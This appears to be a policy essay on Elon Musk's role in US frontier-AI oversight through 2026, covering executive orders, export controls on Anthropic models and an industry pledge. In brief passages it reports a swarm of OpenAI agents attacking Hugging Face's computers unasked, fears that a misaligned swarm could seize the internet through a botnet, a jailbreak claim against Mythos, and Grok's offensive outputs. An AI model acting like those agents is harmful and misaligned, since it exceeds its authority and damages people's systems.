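If Musk disliked government rules but took the danger as seriously as he said, one would expect his own company, xAI, to be unusually careful even when no law compelled it. There is some evidence of care. According to Ben Buchanan, the former Biden adviser, xAI signed a testing agreement with the AI Safety Institute that neither side announced. xAI also signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It rejected the other chapters, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted, as "unworkable". Zvi Mowshowitz, writing in the widely read AI newsletter *The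 Week in AI Governance*, considered the safety chapter by far the most important and was content with xAI signing only that one, provided the company took it seriously.

The rest of Musk's record is worse. In June 2025 he said he would have Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then train on the result (Axios). He also asked X users for "divisive facts", and the replies included Holocaust denial. The next month Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts, and xAI launched Grok 4 almost immediately afterward (Fortune, 2025). Around the start of 2026 Grok caused another scandal by producing sexualized images of real people on X. That spring, respondents to Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) were asked about AI companies, and xAI and the software company Palantir drew the most negative mentions.

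These failures are a bad sign for how xAI would handle a less visible danger, because they happened in a product used in public by millions of people, where mistakes are easy to spot. Still, a company can be careless about offensive chatbot output and take the risk of human extinction seriously. The failures also suggest that mandatory testing would have required real time and effort from xAI.

**The belief that safety rules amount to censorship** would give Musk a principled reason for the same conduct. On this view, the danger is an AI that has learned to distort the truth for political reasons, and a law that requires such distortion increases that danger. xAI's complaint in Colorado closely matches this reasoning. The company describes its mission as building a "maximally truth-seeking" model and treats its choices about training data and guardrails as protected speech. Bloomberg Law's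 *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes the company's objection to having to "embed the state's preferred views" in AI systems.

This explains the Colorado suit better than it explains Musk's silence on frontier rules. Tests for catastrophic dangers don't have to involve a model's politics, and Musk could have attacked Colorado's law and called for such tests in the same post.

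Finally, Musk may have decided that **the safest course was to build the best AI himself**. He had acted on that idea twice before, when he helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and when he started xAI. It would also explain how he could feel "existential dread" and still welcome faster innovation, since he would expect his own company to be the faster one. Yet someone who trusts only his own laboratory should want rules for everyone else. The belief would explain his silence only if he also expected the rules to hold him back more than his rivals, which is plausible for a company that started late and was trying to catch up. That motive is hard to distinguish from commercial interest.

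Commercial interest is probably the main reason for Musk's near silence from the summer of 2025 onward, and the other two beliefs made it easier for him to see that interest as a matter of principle. The evidence is mostly company statements and court filings written by lawyers and lobbyists, so it is an uncertain guide to what Musk himself thought. All the explanations also assume that he was merely passive, which became harder to believe in May 2026, when reporters wrote that he had called Trump about an oversight order.

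## The oversight order of May and June 2026, and the dispute over Musk's part

The order in those reports was the White House's response to fears about hacking with Mythos, the model that Anthropic had withheld from the public in April 2026. Anthropic shared it with the government and a small group of technology and financial companies so they could repair important software first. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that OpenAI soon had a model, GPT-5.5, that did almost as well in OpenAI's own tests and in those of Britain's AI Security Institute.

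The government was already improvising. It had stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, but paid less attention to who was getting GPT-5.5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the response. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested reviewing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles rebuked him on social media, saying the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the tests. Officials took several weeks to negotiate a draft.

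### What the draft contained

Politico published the seven-page draft in *Read Trump's unsigned AI executive order* (Cai, 2026) the day after Trump declined to sign it. Most of it dealt with defending the government's own networks. Agencies would hire more security specialists, and the Treasury would lead a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

Only one section dealt with frontier models. The full text in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes a process with three parts:

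1. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".
2. Developers could ask the government whether a model they were building was likely to count.
3. Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 90 days before they released it to "other trusted partners", and could help choose those partners.

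In the draft, the 90 days end when a company first shares the model with selected outsiders, so the public might have waited longer than 90 days. News reports usually described the period as ending at public release.

All of this was voluntary, and the draft said that nothing in the section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Biden's order, by contrast, had compelled companies to report on their largest models. But the draft offered officials time with a model before anyone else had it, which Biden's reporting rule did not.

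The draft also covered a much narrower range of dangers. Biden's definition of a dangerous model had included help with biological weapons and escape from human control, while the NSA's tests would measure only hacking. For people worried about existential risk, the draft was useful mainly because it would get officials into the habit of examining models before release.

### Who wanted it and who did not

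OpenAI and Anthropic supported the voluntary reviews. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, told reporters the company wanted to innovate "in concert with the government". Both companies already let the government's testing institute examine their models, so the draft would have expanded an existing practice by asking for more time and involving more agencies.

Some of Trump's populist supporters wanted much more. That week, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives signed a letter organized by a group called Humans First. It urged Trump to test and approve powerful models before release.

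The Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark's group, published a poll of Republican voters on 22 May. Kahn reported that 79% wanted the government to test models for safety before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threatened national security. The poll came from an advocacy group, and the second question invites agreement, since few people would want a company to release a model described to them as a national security threat. Still, Republicans had given similar answers to the AI Policy Institute in January 2025. Bannon's letter and the poll both supported something stricter than the draft, so Trump had little to fear from his voters if he signed it.

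David Sacks was the most important opponent. He had stepped down as AI czar in March but still advised the White House. *Silicon override* (2026), a reprint of the Washington Post's report, describes his arguments and how the officials who drafted the order answered them:

- Sacks said reviews would slow American companies and help China. Some officials replied that without reviews, China could turn the new models against the United States.
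- He said companies might have to delay small updates. Officials said the draft would not hold those up.
- He said a later president could abuse the system. Officials pointed out that this order would not bind a later president anyway.

His best argument was that a voluntary review could become compulsory in practice, because no company would want to be the one to release a model without the government's approval. A disclaimer in the text does not prevent that. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), two law scholars who supported the draft, conceded in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that a voluntary program can become the template for a mandatory one, but they thought the risk was worth taking for such a mild measure. They also cited an objection from Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who noted that companies had recently released six models within three months, a pace the government's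 testers might not have matched.

Other companies wanted a shorter review rather than none. Industry officials asked the White House to cut the review from 90 days to 14, according to Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) in Politico's *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*.

### 20 and 21 May

Early that week, three officials, including the science adviser Michael Kratsios, briefed Sacks on the draft. Sacks said he could accept it but wanted a shorter window. On Tuesday 19 May, industry officials received a summary of the order.

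On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. Several chief executives could not come at such short notice and planned to send deputies. Officials were still arguing late that night about how burdensome it would be, and Sacks began to raise objections.

On Thursday morning Sacks phoned Trump. A senior White House official told Politico that Sacks called "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included", and "derailed it". That morning Trump told reporters in the Oval Office that he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. The Associated Press reported the postponement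 by 2:15 pm in Binkley and O'Brien (2026), *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*.

Accounts differ on when Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, spoke with Trump by phone. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks all spoke with him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The Post's most detailed source put Musk's and Zuckerberg's calls on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had decided to postpone. That source said Trump then told his staff the order could not move forward.

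### The conflicting accounts

| Account | When Musk spoke to Trump | What stopped the order |
|---|---|---|
| Semafor, from unnamed people | Does not say | Industry leaders, including Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks, persuaded the White House |
| Axios, from unnamed people | Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning | Mainly Trump's own dislike of regulation; Sacks also "hated" the order |
| Washington Post, from unnamed people | Thursday afternoon, after the decision to postpone | Calls from Sacks and industry leaders, including Musk, helped persuade Trump |
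| Politico's Cai and colleagues, from unnamed people | Does not name Musk | Sacks's call, along with industry complaints and the absence of several chief executives |
| Musk, on X | After Trump declined to sign | Denies that he persuaded Trump |
| Meta | Says Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only after the cancellation | Disputes the Post's report |

In his denial, Musk wrote on X, "I still don't know what was in that executive order," and added that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Pigman (2026) quoted the post in *Who killed Trump's AI order?* and also reported Meta's objection.

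The first claim is plausible. Musk's companies are not on Frazier and Rozenshtein's list of those invited to the signing, so officials may have briefed him less fully than others. But Axios had already published details of the order that week, so he could have argued against it without having read it.

The Post's own reporting partly supports his second claim. Its opening partly credits Musk with changing Trump's mind, but the only source who gave a sequence of events put Musk's call after the decision to postpone. Both could be true if Trump made two decisions, first postponing the ceremony after hearing from Sacks, then telling his staff to stop work on that version after talking to Musk and Zuckerberg. Musk would then be right about the timing but could still have helped turn the delay into a rejection.

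Axios' timing is harder to reconcile with the denial, though both could be right if Musk spoke to Trump late on Thursday morning, after Trump had decided. Semafor's sources said the push worked because Musk and others appealed to accelerationists at the National Economic Council and in Vice President Vance's office. Musk's denial covered only his conversation with the president, so it doesn't rule out that he lobbied those officials earlier.

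Later coverage made the case against Musk look firmer than it was. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* said that the three men's calls had "tipped the scales", citing multiple reports. Those reports disagreed about when Musk's call took place, and Politico's did not mention him. The attribution of one quotation also changed. An unnamed source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted". The Decoder attributed this to a government official, and *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributed it to Sacks.

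Nobody disputes that Musk and Trump talked around the time the order collapsed. The accounts largely agree that Sacks objected before Trump decided and that Trump was receptive. They disagree about whether Musk spoke to Trump before or after the decision, and whether he tried to influence it. Musk did not say in his denial what he and Trump had discussed. None of the reports cites a phone log or a named witness. The anonymous officials had a reason to blame outsiders for an embarrassing day, and Musk and Meta had a reason to deny blocking a measure that many Republicans wanted.

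The evidence against Sacks is therefore much stronger than the evidence against Musk. Sacks's call alone would probably have been enough, because Trump already disliked regulation. But Musk's denial is not much more encouraging for the safety advocates than the accusation. Musk says he did not know what was in the most important federal order on frontier models since Biden's, and nobody, including Musk, has said that he urged Trump to sign it.

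### The order Trump signed

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, twelve days after dropping the first. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* gave most of the credit to Wiles, who worked with Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that their models were only getting stronger, so it could not put off an order forever. Officials worked through the weekend and met at the White House on Monday, with Sacks on the phone. Trump approved the order that night.

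The White House's *PROMOTING ADVANCED ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE INNOVATION AND SECURITY* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, matches the May draft almost word for word, except that it cuts the government's early access from up to 90 days to up to 30. The NSA still decides which models are covered, and the tests are still classified and limited to hacking.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credited Sacks with winning the shorter window and a voluntary system, and reported that he and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had pushed for the clause ruling out licensing. But the May draft was already voluntary and contained that clause in the same words. If Sacks won those two points, he did so before he phoned Trump, and the industry's only visible gain from the cancellation was 60 days.

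CyberScoop reported that Sacks called the change "a game changer" because laboratories could now take part without delaying their releases. He also said some new models would not face even this much review.

Reactions were mixed. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thought it gave officials too much discretion. Lennett quotes his warning that such open-ended orders can lead to control over "content-related matters" as well as security.

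One consequence, WIRED reported, was that Treasury Secretary Bessent could now explore talks with China about a similar framework for both countries. The talks had been on hold until the administration settled its own policy. This came closer to what Tegmark had hoped for in Lisbon, but Bessent rather than Musk was ready to talk to China, and Bessent's concern was hacking.

### The action against Anthropic

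Ten days after the voluntary system began, a government license requirement led Anthropic to shut off two of the strongest American models. On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with extra safeguards for general use. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut both models off for everyone.

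An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed it could "jailbreak" Mythos, meaning trick it into ignoring its safeguards. The official said the administration had first asked Anthropic to hold back the new models, without success. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the complaint apparently came from Amazon.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, known weaknesses that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. It argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law.

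Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, and the government did not publish its evidence. But the order's legal basis looked weak. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

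Commerce loosened the controls two weeks later, letting selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted them entirely after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

### Licensing without a license law

The effect extended to OpenAI's next release. On 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had requested the limited release. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a full launch.

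Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal site Lawfare. He made the argument at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by his own think tank, the Center for American Progress. He wrote that no single step created a licensing regime, but that together the steps amounted to one because every company had seen what happened to Anthropic. In early August, officials reportedly finished the framework that the June order required and then kept it secret.

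Conner's think tank regularly opposes Trump, but people with other politics reached similar conclusions. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment for business clients, warned that the new limits would slow American companies and help Chinese ones. Transformer, which generally favors safety rules, called the system "the worst version" of licensing because officials had acted after the release, without a formal test or an agreed threshold.

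The label fits the summer of 2026. After Commerce lifted the controls, the government relied on requests and on companies' memory of what happened in June to influence them, which may be weaker than a licensing law. Outsiders cannot judge how much the framework requires while it stays secret. A system without published rules also favors companies whose leaders, like Musk, can reach the president by phone.

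Sacks had warned that voluntary review would become compulsory in practice, and something like that happened within weeks. But Commerce did it with export controls, which it could have used whether or not Trump signed the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted this in May, arguing that blocking a careful process would lead to "indiscriminate and panicked" regulation.

### Where the pressure came from

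Eighteen months after Trump's election, the federal government was again examining frontier models before release, and in June it went further than Biden ever had by forcing a company to withdraw two of them. This was mostly the work of officials who feared cyberattacks on banks, hospitals and government networks. They did not need Trump to believe in existential risk, because they could point to a frightening model and they presented the problem as one of national security, much as Samuel Hammond and Dean Ball had suggested a Republican administration might.

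There is little sign that Musk helped them. Neither WIRED's nor Axios' account of how the order came back mentions him. The best evidence of support from his side is xAI's testing agreement of 5 May with the government's institute. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers frequently hand over versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do.

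That agreement makes it a little less likely that Musk objected to voluntary testing itself when he spoke to Trump two weeks later. But Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed similar agreements the same day, so xAI was doing no more than its competitors. Musk may instead have disliked the 90-day wait, which would have hurt a company trying to catch up.

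## Musk's support for a slowdown, and Trump's refusal, September to December 2026

On 12 September 2026, Musk publicly supported slowing the development of frontier AI, three and a half years after he signed the letter asking for a six-month pause. Five days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that he had helped talk Trump out of setting up a body to oversee frontier models. These positions could be consistent, depending on exactly what he agreed to in the first case and objected to in the second.

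### What Musk agreed to

Musk posted "Dario is right" on X soon after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown. Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*, noted that Musk's reply had "only three words", so anything more specific has to come from Amodei's essay.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since roughly the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

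He proposed three steps, which companies and governments did not have to take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
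3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step and called on governments to require it of other companies. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose that companies stop training models.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day. Twin Cities News Talk's *Musk, Altman, And Amodei Agree On Need To Pace AI* (2026) reported that he promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI's systems too. Musk's three words included no promise that xAI would admit evaluators or delay a model, or that he would support a law requiring either.

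News coverage tended to treat the three men alike. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) described three chief executives "publicly calling for a global slowdown". That describes their opinions fairly, but one had changed his company's policy, another had promised to match the change, and Musk had only said he agreed.

Taken literally, Musk's post was also an admission that he had been wrong in 2023. Amodei wrote that pausing or slowing AI "made little sense back then", linking to the letter Musk had signed. Amodei thought the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, so nobody would have known what to do with the extra months. Musk probably meant only to endorse the essay's general idea, which is another reason not to read a detailed policy into his post.

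The post still had some value, because Musk owned a frontier lab and was telling the public that labs like his were moving too fast. But it was much weaker evidence of what he would accept than his 2024 endorsement of SB 1047, a bill with specific duties for companies like his.

Musk's plans for SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, conflicted with a slowdown. *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026), an article for investors, quotes him as saying on an earnings call on 4 August that the company believed it was building AI computing capacity "faster than anyone else". His tentative target was 20 gigawatts by the end of 2027. In the latest quarter, SpaceX had spent $15.83 billion on AI computing, about 86% of its capital spending and six times the revenue of its AI business.

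Those plans came before the essay, so they don't break any promise. A company could also own a lot of computing power and still develop each model slowly. But investment on that scale pays off only if the company uses the computing power, and a long slowdown would make that harder.

### Trump's answer

Trump replied the next day, Sunday 13 September, when reporters found him watching golf at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force*, dates the essay two days earlier, but Amodei published it on Saturday 12 September.

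Trump allowed that "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that," but then complained of "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He wanted to keep America's lead over China, because "whoever wins with AI wins". The previous Thursday he had dismissed outright the fear of extinction, which was the main reason safety advocates gave for wanting guardrails.

Stanciuc pointed out that the call to slow down had come from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which build most of the models America is using to race China. This makes the call harder to dismiss as a complaint from outsiders who don't understand the technology.

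The plan for a coordinated slowdown doesn't address Trump's point about China. Amodei claimed it would preserve the American lead, and he thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. But if American companies slow down by a year and Chinese companies don't, any lead shorter than a year disappears. The plan therefore needs either a long lead or some cooperation from China, and Amodei himself warned that other countries' compliance would be hard to verify.

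Trump's government did make some progress on the second of these. Chinese leader Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in the second half of September, and the White House took steps toward a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. These steps were a small, practical version of what Max Tegmark had hoped for in Lisbon, and Amodei later applauded them.

At home, Trump did not change his position. In the week of Xi's visit, he called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Semafor's Ashley Gold (2026) contrasted this position even with Xi's and described the White House and its allies as isolated in insisting that AI must accelerate without ground rules from governments.

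### The body Musk reportedly opposed

Some administration officials disagreed with Trump. Senior officials had met almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). One result was a draft executive order, separate from the one Trump had signed in June, that called for a self-regulatory organization for companies making the most advanced models. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* attributed its account of the order to two people who had seen a draft.

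Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed such a body, modeled on FINRA, the private organization that polices American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, but it can fine them or expel them from the business, and a government agency supervises it. The AI body would have used the industry's money to set safety standards for high-risk models and test those models before release. If it had also received FINRA's power to punish, it would have been much stronger than the voluntary reviews in the June order.

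Both of the options under discussion in Washington were for bodies run by industry, as Constantin (2026) explained in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*. The government would have called for the body's creation. Many headlines called this a fight over AI regulation, which suggests that Musk was opposing a government regulator, but he was not, at least in this case.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 17 September that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had each raised concerns about the plan with Trump. *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜* (정, 2026), on the Korean news site iNews24, gives a detailed summary. The three men reportedly feared that the body would concentrate influence in the leading companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also objected to how it would be set up and run, and leaned toward keeping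 the existing rules.

This fear had some basis. Hadas Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported on 14 September that the companies discussing a standards body were Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Companies that write safety standards can choose ones they already meet and their competitors don't.

The reports disagree about when Musk spoke to Trump. 정 describes meetings "in recent weeks", while Duprey reports three phone calls in the week before 17 September. If Duprey is right, Musk lobbied against the body in the same week that he agreed with Amodei. If 정 is right, he may have done so in August.

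The earlier dates fit better with other reporting. The draft order had already stalled by late August, and Constantin's article of 4 September mentions a reported call from Zuckerberg to Trump about the proposed regulator. This timing also makes Musk's influence uncertain. The Korean reporter 권 (2026) writes in *젠슨황·저커버그·머스크, 트럼프 설득해 AI규제기구 무산* that, according to the Journal's sources, the three men had succeeded in stopping the regulator. But if Musk first objected in September, the plan had already stalled by then.

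The push for a slowdown faced other obstacles. David Sacks had been telling Trump to keep regulation to a minimum, while White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued for more oversight. Trump himself thought that slowing AI down could help China and that the government's existing tools were enough, so the lobbyists, as in May, were telling him something he already believed.

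The evidence about Musk again comes secondhand from anonymous sources. 정's article includes no response from him, though it is a short summary of another newspaper's story and could easily have left one out. In May, Musk had publicly denied persuading Trump to drop the first oversight order. The September story is more specific about what he opposed and why, and the motive it reports is very believable because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are his company's main rivals.

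### Whether the two positions are consistent

The best defense of Musk is that he objected to who would be in charge of the slowdown. He could sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still refuse to let three competitors decide when his company may release a model. If he thought those competitors were careless, he might even expect the body to make AI more dangerous by giving them official approval.

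He could also say that he had never asked for an industry body. He had told Tucker Carlson in 2024 that he wanted a regulator. A body that the companies fund and run is a poor substitute, and people with no stake in xAI share that concern. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critical response to Amodei's essay, asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

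But this defense works only if Musk wanted something better than the industry body. The three men reportedly preferred the existing rules. The main federal rule for frontier models was the June order, which relies on voluntary reviews and has no means of slowing anyone down. If Musk objected to self-regulation on principle, he could have asked Trump for a government regulator instead, but no such request appears in these accounts of the lobbying.

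Helping to block an industry standards body also conflicts with Amodei's essay, whose second step was for frontier companies to agree on common safety standards with the government's help. Such a body would have been an obvious way to do that, and the companies most likely to dominate it were the same ones that would have to cooperate in any slowdown. Musk can consistently agree with Amodei that AI is moving too fast while rejecting this part of the plan, but it is much harder to agree with the whole essay and also help to block the body. It is unclear from his comment "Dario is right" whether he was agreeing with the whole essay or only with the point about speed.

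The accounts attribute the arguments to the three men as a group, which may be unfair to Musk. Zuckerberg had publicly opposed a uniform slowdown and said companies already had enough responsibility and incentive to build safe technology. Musk may have wanted the same outcome for a different reason. If he spoke to Trump in August, he may also have changed his mind by 12 September, after more evidence emerged of AI agents running out of control.

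Commercial interest explains both positions without a change of mind. Depending on whom it restrains, a slowdown can preserve the leading companies' position or give a company that is behind time to catch up. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Musk's company was trying to catch up, so it could gain from a slowdown that held back the leaders but lose badly if the leaders wrote the rules.

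The two positions are compatible, but Musk has given little reason to think he holds both out of principle. He could do so by naming a binding rule he would accept for xAI as well as its rivals, as he did in 2024.

### The White House lunch and the accord

On 29 September, the day he ordered agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", Trump hosted the heads of the big technology companies for lunch. Musk sat on his left and Huang on his right, according to a seating chart Trump posted. Others at the lunch included Amodei, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, Vice President Vance and Bessent.

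At another event that day Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. After the lunch he announced that he and a large group of AI leaders had signed a voluntary accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, reported that the accord would include internal and external reviews of AI. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," Trump told reporters.

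Zuckerberg was the pledge's main author. In *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, Semafor's Ashley Gold (2026) traced the idea to the state dinner for Xi the week before, where Zuckerberg sat next to Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and sent a draft around before the lunch. Huang helped win over the other guests, and Politico's sources said he and administration officials also worked on the text.

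The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. Stan (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* that it asks AI companies for four layers of safety controls but sets no penalties or timeline. A company that ignored it would risk some embarrassment and perhaps Trump's displeasure. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and did not have to be the last thing the industry did.

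Musk's attendance at the lunch doesn't establish that he signed the accord. Nadella and Bezos also attended, and neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed. Even a signature would be weak evidence of his views, because the accord was mild enough for Zuckerberg and Huang to accept, and both had played down the danger of AI escaping control.

Two of the three men who reportedly opposed the standards body helped produce a weaker alternative within two weeks of the Journal's story. If the danger of the standards body was that a few companies would write the rules for everyone, a pledge drafted by the head of Meta has a similar flaw, and it does less harm only because nobody can enforce it.

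Amodei was more positive, writing in November that the accord had advocated steps similar to his own proposal for outside evaluators inside each company. So the lunch produced some official support for the least controversial part of the plan Musk had endorsed, but nothing that would limit how fast companies improve their models.

### The position in December

Amodei next asked for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, proposed legislation built on five principles:

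- companies would have to assess the risks of their models;
- they would have to submit to testing and audits;
- they would have to admit embedded evaluators;
- speed limits would prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself;
- the law would pace the frontier as a whole.

He still opposed stopping or pausing AI, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable".

This tests Musk's position better than the September essay did. The first three principles resemble the duties in SB 1047, which he supported. The speed limits go further and could restrict how xAI uses the computing power it is buying. Musk agreed in September that AI should slow down, but that did not commit him to any of this. His reported objection to the standards body does not commit him to opposing it either, because Congress would write the rules instead of his rivals.

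The administration still relies mainly on voluntary measures. In October, Trump's new "super intelligence" task force took on the job of reconciling what *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) called "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". The side that wanted more oversight has since lost an important member, Wiles. She had coordinated AI policy across the government for eight months but is no longer chief of staff, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*.

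## What the episode shows about relying on a sympathetic insider

A sympathetic insider is a person with access to power who shares a movement's concern but does not answer to the movement. Musk fit that description closely in November 2024. The hope that he would protect oversight of frontier AI rested on five premises, and enough has happened since to judge most of them.

### The five premises two years later

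| Premise | Verdict in December 2026 | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Musk believes AI could be catastrophic | Borne out | Evidence that he privately thinks otherwise |
| He makes the subject a priority once he has power | Failed | Proof that he lobbied for it in private |
| Trump listens to him about AI | Undecided | A decision that clearly followed from his advice |
| He asks for the oversight that safety advocates want | Failed, on present evidence | A record of such a request |
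| Trump sides with him when other advisers object | Undecided | A dispute in which Musk argued for safety rules |

Musk kept warning that AI could annihilate humanity, both while he worked for the government and after he left. But his belief in the danger was less useful to safety advocates than it seemed, because someone who fears AI can favor many different remedies, including building it himself.

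Musk did not prioritize AI safety even when his access to Trump was at its best. In November 2024, the columnist Parmy Olson predicted that he would put ideology before money. She changed her mind roughly two months later, when Trump repealed the Biden AI order and Musk said nothing. In *Musk's abrupt silence on AI concerns is deafening*, she concluded that his priorities were political capital and his own business interests. His silence was weak evidence for this, since Trump had promised the repeal long before, but much stronger evidence emerged over the next year and a half.

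Musk clearly had access to Trump. Trump took his calls about AI and, in September 2026, seated him at his side at the White House lunch. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Corrects Himself From AI to SI* (2026) describes Musk standing next to Trump after a White House technology meeting and talking about jobs, abundance and health care. When Musk said "AI", he apologized and switched to "SI", the name Trump had just ordered federal agencies to use.

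An insider can have access to a decision maker without influencing what they do. There is no clear case of Musk changing Trump's decisions on AI policy. When he reportedly lobbied Trump against oversight, Trump was already leaning that way.

As far as anyone can tell, Musk did not **ask for the right policy**. No reporter has described him urging Trump to adopt a rule for frontier models, and in the one detailed account of his lobbying, from September 2026, he opposed an industry standards body. He may have made a private request that never leaked, so this conclusion is less certain than the one on priority.

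The episode never fairly tested whether Musk could win support for safety rules, because he would first have had to argue for them. The closest thing to a test came in September 2026, when Musk joined the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI in backing a slowdown. Within days, Trump called AI risks a "hoax", described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy" and said he was himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

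That is discouraging, but Trump's position changes. Two weeks later he was relying on companies to police themselves while also considering a ten-member board to oversee the industry (James, 2026, *Trump Swats Down AI Regulation, Urges ‘Tremendous Self-Policing’ Among ‘Super Intelligence’ Companies*). In June, Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent had persuaded him to sign a version of the order he had dropped after David Sacks phoned him. Other people could sometimes change Trump's mind about AI, but nobody knows whether Musk could have changed it in favor of safety.

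### Why shared belief was not enough

For the hope to be realized, all five premises had to hold, so their chances multiply. The figures below are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. Each is the chance that a premise holds if all the premises above it do.

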